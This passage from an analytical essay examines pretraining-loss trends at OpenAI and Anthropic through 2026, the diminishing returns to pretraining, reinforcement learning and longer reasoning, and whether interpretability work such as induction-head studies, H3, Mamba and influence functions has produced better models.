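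The early-period average covers an uneven decline, most of which came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and says the new improvement began with GPT-5.3.

### The disappointing runs of 2024

With these numbers, we can reassess the reports from late 2024 that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had missed its target. Such reports contributed to a wider belief that pretraining was finished. In early 2025, Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* of growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall".

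OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Its loss of 0.876 was the lowest of any OpenAI model up to then, but the improvement on GPT-4 was small. A later model has reached 0.732, so the floor for this code can't be higher than that. With the floor at 0.732 and the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 corresponds to about 3.3 times the compute, or less if the floor is lower. If OpenAI used ten times GPT-4's compute, which was one of Gwern's guesses, the model improved less than that law predicts.

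This is only suggestive, because the exponent comes from web text rather than code, OpenAI has not published the compute or its own forecast, and a change of tokenizer may hide part of the gain. Still, the reports were probably right that pretraining at OpenAI was going slowly. The conclusion that it had hit a wall was wrong, since the loss fell by about 0.14 in 2026.

### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic's numbers are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so only the trends are comparable. 机器之心 lists these values:

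| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
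| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The outlet's own figures show a milder change than the sharp downward turn it describes in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by about 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and by between 0.02 and 0.03 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. The rate rises clearly only when the unreleased models are included. From Mythos Preview to the November model, the loss fell by about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times the early rate. Anthropic therefore sped up too, but by much less than the sevenfold change at OpenAI.

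### Time on the horizontal axis

Both companies plotted loss against dates, but scaling laws relate loss to compute. Loss can fall faster every year even if returns to compute diminish as before. Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but would still like to see the same plot with training compute on the x-axis.

The power law shows how the two are connected. If L = E + k/C^a and compute C changes over time, then

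dL/dt = −a(L − E) × g

where g is the growth rate of compute, meaning the yearly change in its natural logarithm. The loss falls faster if g rises, even though a, E and k stay the same. C can also stand for effective compute, which counts a recipe that is twice as efficient as twice the compute.

Inverting the formula gives the growth in effective compute that each of METR's two slopes would require. Nobody has published the loss floor for OpenAI's code, so the table gives results for three assumed values. It again uses the exponent of 0.178, with a typical loss of 0.90 for the early period and 0.83 for 2026.

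| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute, 2022–2025 | Yearly growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 14 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 45 times |

Earlier sections estimated that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year and that better algorithms add a factor of about three, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. These are rough numbers, and the right-hand column depends heavily on the floor, but in every row the slow years fall far short of 15. The fast decline of 2026 is close to what an unchanged scaling law would give a company whose effective compute grew at the usual rate and went into pretraining. An unchanged exponent can therefore explain the curve, though a better one is still possible. To show whether the exponent has improved, a lab would have to publish the losses of one training recipe at several compute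 budgets.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

The calculation fits the explanation that LessWrong user gw (2026) considers the leading one in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years, and once it fixed the problem, it could apply the delayed research and the unused compute together. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which was enough time for another large run of three or four months.

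Anthropic's curve also supports this account. If an industry-wide factor had caused the sevenfold change, Anthropic's curve should show a similar break, but its break is much smaller.

Another candidate is help from AI itself. METR spent months inside Anthropic studying this. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) publishes its conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the public version as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, quotes METR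 as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

This evidence concerns Anthropic's overall progress in ability, and it explains OpenAI's loss less well. The break in the loss came in February 2026, and a large run takes months, so the research behind the first of the better models must date from 2025, when AI agents were much less useful to researchers. dprkay also guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months to show up in a model. AI help more plausibly explains what happened later in the year.

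If the loss has been falling quickly because of a backlog of research, it should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out. If AI systems are speeding up the research, each better model should help produce the next, and the fast decline should continue. Pachocki leans toward the second prediction for the near future. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

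### Whether the fall is an artefact

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how OpenAI made its measurements. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts that this is the cause but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

The tokenizer is one possible source of error. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the change. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file of code into 1,000 tokens and the new one, with its larger vocabulary, splits it into 900. A model whose total loss on the file is 910 has a loss per token of 0.91 with the old tokenizer and 1.01 with the new one, though it predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected switch would therefore make progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o look smaller than it was. A tokenizer change could produce the drop in 2026 only if OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer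 that splits the same code into about 18 percent more tokens.

The small size of the test set matters less because every model is tested on the same code, so much of the random error cancels in comparisons between models. Bias in the test set would be a more serious problem. If OpenAI put more code into its training mix in 2026, for example, loss would fall more on code than on other text. Raschka mentions adjusting the share of code in the mix as an unglamorous change that still brings gains.

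OpenAI at least did not choose the test after seeing the result, since it already used held-out internal code to track GPT-4.5, according to the software company Weights & Biases. Anthropic's losses also fell in 2026, by its own measurements. Pretraining has therefore almost certainly improved, but the factor of seven is less certain.

### Training compute of the Claude models

On the day of Kaplan's post, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and another author of the 2020 laws, wrote that people overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models take. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that many took far fewer.

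For scale, 10²⁶ operations is 170 times Chinchilla's training compute but a fifth of the compute used in the largest pretraining runs that Mohri and colleagues cite. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that because the statement says "most", it could be true even if Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5, the models with the lowest losses in the table, all took more. Anthropic has not given a figure for any single model.

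The figure also covers only the run that produced each model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments and synthetic data need huge amounts of it. But he thinks better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability. He expects a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run.

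If that is right, Anthropic lowered its loss largely by improving its training recipe, which reduces the scaling law's coefficient. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found gains of this kind in small models. A developer that kept its recipe fixed would still face the same diminishing returns as before.

### Gains that the loss does not register

To compare models by ability, Kaplan uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives the scores alongside the losses:

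| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

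Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models in the public setup, so comparing scores within a company is safer than comparing them between the two companies.

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Across the three Claude Sonnet models, the score rose by 10.5 points while the loss stayed the same to three decimal places.

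The score's rate of increase also did not track the fall in loss. GPT-4o and o3 came out eleven months apart, so the score rose by about 24 points a year while the loss stayed flat. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 27 points in 19 months, or about 17 a year, although the loss was falling much faster by the end of that period. METR also found no matching speed-up in the capability index.

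The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that three METR researchers have since suggested a reason for the gap between perplexity and measured capability. Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens. The loss measures one prediction at a time, while most capability tests let a model write at length before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed research note.

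In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates the share of progress that isn't reflected in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web pages or mixed text. Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to closed models.

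The loss is still useful. Anthropic's November model has a loss 0.012 below that of Fable 5.2 and a score 6.9 points higher, and both companies use the loss to forecast how good a model will be. But it is hard to forecast specific abilities from the loss. Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

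Premise 4, that progress needs something other than more data and parameters, was thus roughly true of OpenAI between GPT-4 and the start of 2026. But the progress came mostly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the premise gives no particular support to interpretability research.

### How reinforcement learning adds ability

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts at problems. In a common version, the model tries a math problem eight times and a program checks the final answers. If two are right, each of those gets a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes every token of the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token of the other six less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Over many problems, the model more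 often does things that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has only an 8 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that solves it 10 percent of the time has a 57 percent chance. Pretraining still matters partly because a better base model sometimes solves harder problems, which gives it more to learn from.

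Longer reasoning adds ability in a different way, by letting a model do more computation on a question. A network with N parameters performs about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, however hard the question is. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering gives the model 10,000 passes through the network instead of one, and each pass can build on what the earlier ones wrote. Reinforcement learning taught models to use this extra computation well.

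Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. It also notes that over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies spent more compute on each answer. Because these changes happened together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Another measure, from a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning had not targeted that setup, so the recent gains may be narrower than those from pretraining.

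In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger uses the same history to question whether AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but each company sped up only once. Anthropic's speedup may have come later simply because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. That is a reasonable explanation of the scores, but it doesn't directly explain a falling pretraining loss, which both companies measure before reinforcement learning begins.

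### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring them, mostly on math problems. They found that the pass rate R on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. An invented example could have R₀ = 30 percent, A = 60 percent, B = 1 and M = 1,000 GPU-hours.

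| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | – |
| 100 | 32.7% | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 12.3 points |
| 10,000 | 57.3% | 12.3 points |
| 100,000 | 59.7% | 2.4 points |

A lab that stopped at 10,000 hours might think that each tenfold increase was worth 12 points, and the next one would disappoint it. Once C is much larger than M, the remaining distance to the ceiling is approximately

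A − R ≈ (A − R₀)·(M/C)^B

This is a power law with a limit, the same form as the pretraining law, with A in the place of the irreducible loss.

Khatri and colleagues used the curve to accurately forecast a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours from its first half. They also found that many details of the algorithm affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while other choices, including a larger model and more room for reasoning, raised the ceiling. The ceiling is thus a property of one model and recipe on one set of problems, and a lab can start a new curve with a better base model or new kinds of task.

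Ord is more pessimistic because reinforcement learning gives a model much less information per token than pretraining does. In 10,000 tokens of pretraining, the model gets feedback on 10,000 predictions. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds only 1 percent of the time, an attempt carries 0.08 bits on average. These bits are worth more than an average bit of web text because they record whether the model did what the developer wanted, but each one takes a great deal of compute.

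In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared two charts that OpenAI released with o1. Each tenfold increase in compute, whether for reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, raised accuracy on a math exam by a roughly constant amount. But the gains from reinforcement learning were only about half as large, so an improvement that takes 100 times as much reasoning compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. This estimate relies on two charts for one early model, without numbers on their compute axes, and later recipes may well do better.

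His other point, which is harder to dispute, is that the early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because it started as such a small part of the training budget. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total budget by only 9 percent if it starts at 1 percent of the total, but makes the budget 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. dprkay guesses that reinforcement learning already takes so much of training compute that its share may be unable to double again, which might slow progress. Once its share stops growing, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

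### Returns to longer reasoning

A model is pretrained once, but reasoning uses compute every time it answers. A model that uses 100 billion parameters performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 10¹⁴ operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10¹⁶. A billion of these longer answers would take 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of McCandlish's limit for training a model.

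If accuracy rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in reasoning, as in OpenAI's o1 charts, then each further gain of that size multiplies the price of an answer by ten. Ord has argued that much of the progress since 2024 came from this kind of spending, and that some AI agents now cost about as much per hour as a human worker. Progress that depends on ever longer reasoning would have to stop when the agent cost more than the worker.

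Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A comment on the piece proposes checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. In Ord's break-even case, the two grow at the same rate. If task length doubles every four months and cost every eight, the cost per hour of human work halves every eight months, and the spending can continue. If cost doubles faster than task length, Ord is right to expect a limit.

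## Whether understanding a model's internals leads to better models

Even if returns to pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all diminish, the case for interpretability still needs premise 5, that interpretability can supply the missing progress. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go from the first claim to the second in one paragraph of their April survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, where they write that scaling is "increasingly encountering bottlenecks" and that developers should now improve models from the "inside". They give no measurement of the bottlenecks there, and when the survey came out, OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster than before. They could still be right that developers should improve models from the inside, even if they are wrong about the bottlenecks.

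### Repeated data and a bend in the loss curve

The clearest case of interpretability helping to explain a loss curve is Anthropic's *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained transformers on 100 billion tokens each. In a typical set of runs, 90 percent of the tokens were fresh and 10 percent came from a small sample repeated many times. The researchers kept the 10 percent share fixed and varied the sample's size, from a billion tokens repeated 10 times to 10 million tokens repeated 1,000 times. They measured the loss on text that contained none of the repeated sample.

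For a model with 800 million parameters, repeating about 100 million tokens 100 times did the most harm. It raised the loss to roughly that of an ordinary model with 340 to 400 million parameters. Repeating 0.1 percent of the data thus cut the model's effective size by about half, although 90 percent of its training text was not repeated. Repeating a larger sample fewer times, or a smaller sample more times, did much less harm.

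The damage also depended on model size. With about 120 repeats, the losses followed the usual straight line on logarithmic axes up to 100 million parameters and then bent away from it. A developer who saw only those losses might have concluded that making models larger no longer helped.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest a reason based on simple arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a model half that size has about 2.2. Text that a model has memorized has a loss of zero. If memorizing the repeated tenth uses up half the model's capacity, its average training loss is

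0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favors memorization even though the model gets worse at predicting everything else. A large sample repeated a few times is too much to memorize, and memorizing a tiny sample takes up little of the model's capacity.

That explanation uses only losses. The researchers then used interpretability to find out what the model had lost. They looked at induction heads, the circuits that continue patterns from earlier in the text. One attention head marks each position with the token that came before it. A later head looks for an earlier position marked with the current token, and makes the token at that position more likely to come next. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and the text reaches "Harry" again, the second head finds "Potter", because "Harry" came before it. The circuit can do this for names that weren't in the training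 data, so it is a general skill rather than a memorized fact.

Repeated training data damaged models' ability to copy text far more than it damaged their overall prediction. When 3 percent of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful frequency, test loss rose by no more than if the model had been 15 percent smaller. The drop in a score for induction heads was equivalent to making the model 32 percent smaller, on average. On a test of copying a paragraph from *Harry Potter*, models trained on repeated data performed like ordinary ones a third of their size. Even one-layer models, which copy by a simpler rule, showed the effect. Late in a passage about the Potters, an ordinary model gave "ters" a probability above 97 percent after "Pot", while one trained on repeated data gave it less than 4 percent.

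These results suggest that memorized text displaced general copying circuits, though the researchers describe this only as a possible mechanism. They tried to trace the damage inside a two-layer model but couldn't tell whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it. Induction heads were disproportionately damaged only when repeated data made up a fairly small share of the training data. This damage accompanies the bend in the curve, but nobody has shown that it causes most of the bend.

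The study explains why models trained on repeated data depart from the power law, but it doesn't explain the power law itself. Removing the repeats restores the ordinary curve, with the same coefficient and exponent. Developers also didn't need interpretability to find this remedy. Researchers had reported in 2021 that duplicated documents harm language models. In the study's experiments, the damage peaked as the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, and developers can monitor that loss without looking inside the network.

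### What theory and interpretability offer each other

Hernandez and colleagues knew of only one other result that connected circuits to the loss in this way. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues propose a division of labor that might produce more such results. They compare interpretability to biology because it describes the parts of trained networks. They also hope for a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would resemble physics and predict quantities such as the loss from the equations of training.

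A theory of this kind could establish when interpretability researchers' assumptions are true. They often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space and that only a few features matter for any one input. The theory could also explain why training builds one circuit and not another. Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists specific things to explain. Several have modeled how induction heads form, and Liu and Gore's account of network width builds on superposition.

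This exchange has not yet explained the scaling curve. Simon and colleagues list predicting exponents as an open problem and say no framework can do it robustly in realistic settings. They also write that measured exponents do not look like simple fractions, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/3.

Their best practical example came from mathematics, without anyone inspecting a trained network. Developers who widen a network normally have to lower its learning rate, and searching for the new value at full scale takes a lot of compute. By analyzing networks of infinite width, theorists found a way to set up the parameters and updates so that the best learning rate stays almost constant as width increases. Developers can now tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it in a large one. The compute saved amounts to a lower coefficient in the scaling law.

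### The argument from persistent failures and narrower searches

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) makes the strongest case that understanding can lead to better models. The paper points out that some failures persist or get worse as models grow, including hallucinations, biases, vulnerability to inputs designed to mislead, and catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Standard tests detect these failures without explaining them, so developers must guess at solutions. Even a partial explanation could rule out some guesses.

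If a failure does not shrink with scale, developers need another way to fix it, however well scaling works for everything else. This argument is better because it doesn't depend on diminishing returns, but it applies to particular failures and has little bearing on the overall loss.

Orgad and colleagues also argue that developers mostly improve network designs by trial and error, and that understanding a model's internals could narrow the search. Suppose a lab has 200 ideas, two of which work, and can test only 20. If it picks at random, it has a 19 percent chance of finding at least one that works. If researchers can first rule out 160 of the bad ideas, testing 20 of the remaining 40 at random raises that chance to 76 percent.

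Orgad and colleagues say that a successful insight should lead to decisions people would not have made otherwise. Their own examples meet this demanding standard to different degrees.

### Induction heads and the design of H3 and Mamba

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models avoid this by summarizing earlier text in a fixed-size memory, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used research on induction heads to find out why.

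Fu and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears within a string of letters and again at the end, and the model has to name the letter that followed the first marker. In the recall task, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". Two existing state-space designs, S4D and GSS, did badly. They concluded that these designs could not reliably remember a token that followed a particular event or compare tokens across the text.

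They designed a layer called H3 to do both. One part keeps a short record of the latest tokens, another stores information over the whole text, and multiplications between them let the layer check for a match. They then trained 12-layer language models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text.

| Design | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity on web text | Loss in nats |
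|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | 3.21 |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 3.18 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 3.04 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | 3.03 |
| GSS with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 | 2.99 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 | 2.98 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, lowering the loss by 0.13 nats compared with GSS. This is good evidence that the diagnosis was useful. But the artificial tasks are an imperfect guide to language, since GSS did worse than S4D on both and better on real text. The last two rows also weaken the claim that understanding made the difference, because adding two ordinary attention layers to the older GSS design gave almost the same result as adding them to H3. The difference is 0.01 nats, half the variation that Kaplan and colleagues found between random seeds.

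Mamba came a year later. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, used the induction task and a second task, selective copying, in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens and ignore filler between them. A simplified state-space memory works like this:

new memory = a × (old memory) + b × (current token)

In earlier designs, a and b were the same for every token, so the network wrote filler into its memory just as it did useful words. Gu and Dao let these settings depend on the token. For a filler token, the network can set a to 1 and b to 0, which leaves the memory unchanged. With this change, accuracy on selective copying rose from 18.3 to 97.0 percent. A Mamba model trained on induction sequences of 256 tokens then solved sequences of more than a million, while no other method worked beyond twice the training length.

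Gu and Dao compared loss curves on real text for models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Mamba scaled better than the other designs without attention, but it only matched a strong modern transformer recipe, so it improved neither the coefficient nor the exponent over that recipe. Gu and Dao also report that Mamba generally matches transformers twice its size, but that comparison is with models such as Pythia, which used an older recipe. Mamba's clear advantage was that it generated text four to five times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

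Someone might have made the same design choice without interpretability. Gu and Dao say that the induction task helped motivate their design, so Orgad and colleagues are right to count it as an influence. But Gu and Dao also relate their mechanism to the gates in older recurrent networks, and other researchers had used a version of selective copying in 2019. Interpretability provided a precise test of what was missing, but it may not have provided the solution.

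The solution was also incomplete. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) reports that pure Mamba models still lag behind transformers on tasks that need strong copying or learning from examples in the prompt, the abilities that induction heads are supposed to support. An 8-billion-parameter hybrid, with attention in 7 percent of its layers, beat a transformer of the same size on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. A later survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), treats H3 as the first design to close most of the gap and Mamba's selectivity as the replacement for H3's fixed mechanism. H3 and Mamba gave developers useful new designs and had lower loss than older state-space models of the same size. Fu and colleagues compared models at only one size, so their results can't show a change in the scaling exponent.

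### Influence functions and the choice of training data

Orgad and colleagues' main example for training data comes from robotics. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, trained robots to imitate human demonstrations and used influence functions to estimate which demonstrations helped. An influence function predicts how a result would change if one training example counted for slightly more:

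Influence = −(slope of the result) × (1/curvature of the training loss) × (slope of the example's loss)

Suppose a network has one parameter, the curvature is 2, and the slope of a demonstration's loss is −4, so raising the parameter makes the robot imitate that demonstration better. Giving the demonstration a small extra weight w then raises the parameter by 2w. If the robot's expected result improves by 0.03 for each unit increase in the parameter, the demonstration's influence is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, and it is worth keeping. Real networks have millions of parameters, so the influence has to be approximated, but the method avoids retraining the robot once for every demonstration.

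In the most striking result, a robot performed better when trained on less than a third of the data. That result comes from one simulated task with 300 demonstrations, using a version of the method that also scores the quality of each demonstration. In another simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse. Calculating the influences takes about as much compute as training, so using less data saves less compute overall.

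In a test with a real robot, the method corrected a specific mistake. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. It had learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, because white backgrounds and horizontal pulls often occurred together in the demonstrations. After influence-based selection of the demonstrations, its success rate rose from 44 to 84 percent, over 25 attempts. The method ranked the demonstrations automatically, so nobody had to understand the mistake, and it is debatable whether this counts as interpretability. The experiments are also too small to show a scaling exponent.

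For language models, *DATE-LM* (2025) compared several such methods for choosing pretraining data. All of them beat random selection at their best settings but could do worse with badly chosen ones. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that researchers should go beyond ranking documents for one training run, find out why certain text helps, and turn the reason into a rule that others can reuse.

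In their main example, Coalson and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small language model less toxic. They first removed the documents that most influenced toxic output. Dropping 10 percent of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Dropping half reduced it by a third but raised perplexity by 21 percent, an increase of 0.19 nats in loss. They then examined the influence scores and found that common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text were inflating them. After correcting for this, they penalized only about 2 percent of tokens during pretraining. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

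This is a better example than the robot experiments of understanding leading to better training, because researchers found out why a method was failing and changed it. The change improved the model's behavior, but neither the coefficient nor the exponent of the loss. Matlin and colleagues add that nobody has tried the rule on a different body of text, or compared it with a classifier that needs little compute while counting the compute spent on finding the rule. They say their own position fails if such rules can't beat simpler filters at equal total compute. The same condition should apply to any claim that interpretability produces better models.

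### Training results from 2026

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied influence functions to single components of a network instead of its whole loss. They looked for the training text that builds induction heads in Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters. Much of it was highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and database records. They then retrained the models, changing at most 10 percent of the samples. Duplicating the most influential samples made induction heads form earlier, and withholding them delayed or weakened the heads. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

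They also used a language model to identify patterns in the influential samples and write code that generates similar text. Text based on results from the smallest model sped up the formation of induction heads in the larger models too. The models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt improved as the heads formed.

Here interpretability directly guided training, and the random baseline shows that the choice of samples mattered. The extra samples raised induction-head scores early on, but models trained without them eventually reached similar scores. The experiments therefore don't show a lower coefficient, which would be a lasting advantage. They also measured induction heads rather than the compute needed to reach a given loss.

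Another approach is to design a network to be understandable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, which routes part of each prediction through a module of separate concepts. A later training stage of 150 billion tokens, with more code in the mix, raised its average benchmark accuracy by 10 percentage points and improved most measures of interpretability. That gain is relative to the same model before the extra training, so it shows that an interpretable model can keep improving, but not that interpretability made it better than an ordinary model would have been.

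The white-box transformers of Yi Ma's research group follow a similar idea. The group starts from a mathematical goal, to represent data compactly and with few active elements, and derives each layer as a step towards it. The resulting networks came close to standard transformers at classifying images, which is an achievement for networks whose parts have a known purpose. This shows that a network can be made understandable with little loss of accuracy, but not that understanding improves accuracy. The understanding also comes from a theory about data rather than from studying a trained network.

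### Simpler methods as competitors

Steering allows the most direct comparison between interpretability and ordinary methods. *AxBench* (2025) tests ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. Researchers can turn up the matching feature in a sparse autoencoder, fine-tune the model, or ask for the concept in the prompt. According to Orgad and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning often did better than the interpretability methods.

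Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders, because their performance depends heavily on which features researchers pick and how they label them. With a supervised procedure for both steps, autoencoders came close to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. This weakens the original result but doesn't reverse it. Nearly equaling a simple method is a modest success, especially since autoencoders need more expertise and, in this version, labeled examples.

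The benchmark tests ways of controlling finished models, so it does not settle whether interpretability can improve training. It does show why baselines matter, since a method can do better than other interpretability methods and still do worse than a well-written prompt.

Orgad and colleagues also cite an analysis by Mosbach and colleagues (2024) of how other researchers use interpretability papers. Researchers mostly cite these papers for ideas, not for changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

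Orgad and colleagues blame this partly on incentives. Journals and conferences reward new methods and may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Citation counts can also understate influence, because AI companies do not publish everything they do, and one idea can matter more than a hundred unused papers. These points are fair, but they only explain why evidence might be missing. Orgad and colleagues themselves write that many lines of interpretability research still lack decisive evidence that they beat the alternatives.

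### The bitter lesson

In the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first but is later overtaken by general methods that can use more computation. For example, chess programs designed around human strategy lost to programs that searched far more positions. If Sutton is right, a network designed around circuits that people understand may outperform other networks only briefly.

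Two results fit this prediction. The head start in Chen and colleagues' experiments disappeared with more training, and Mohri and colleagues found that carefully filtered text lost its advantage over unfiltered text as compute grew.

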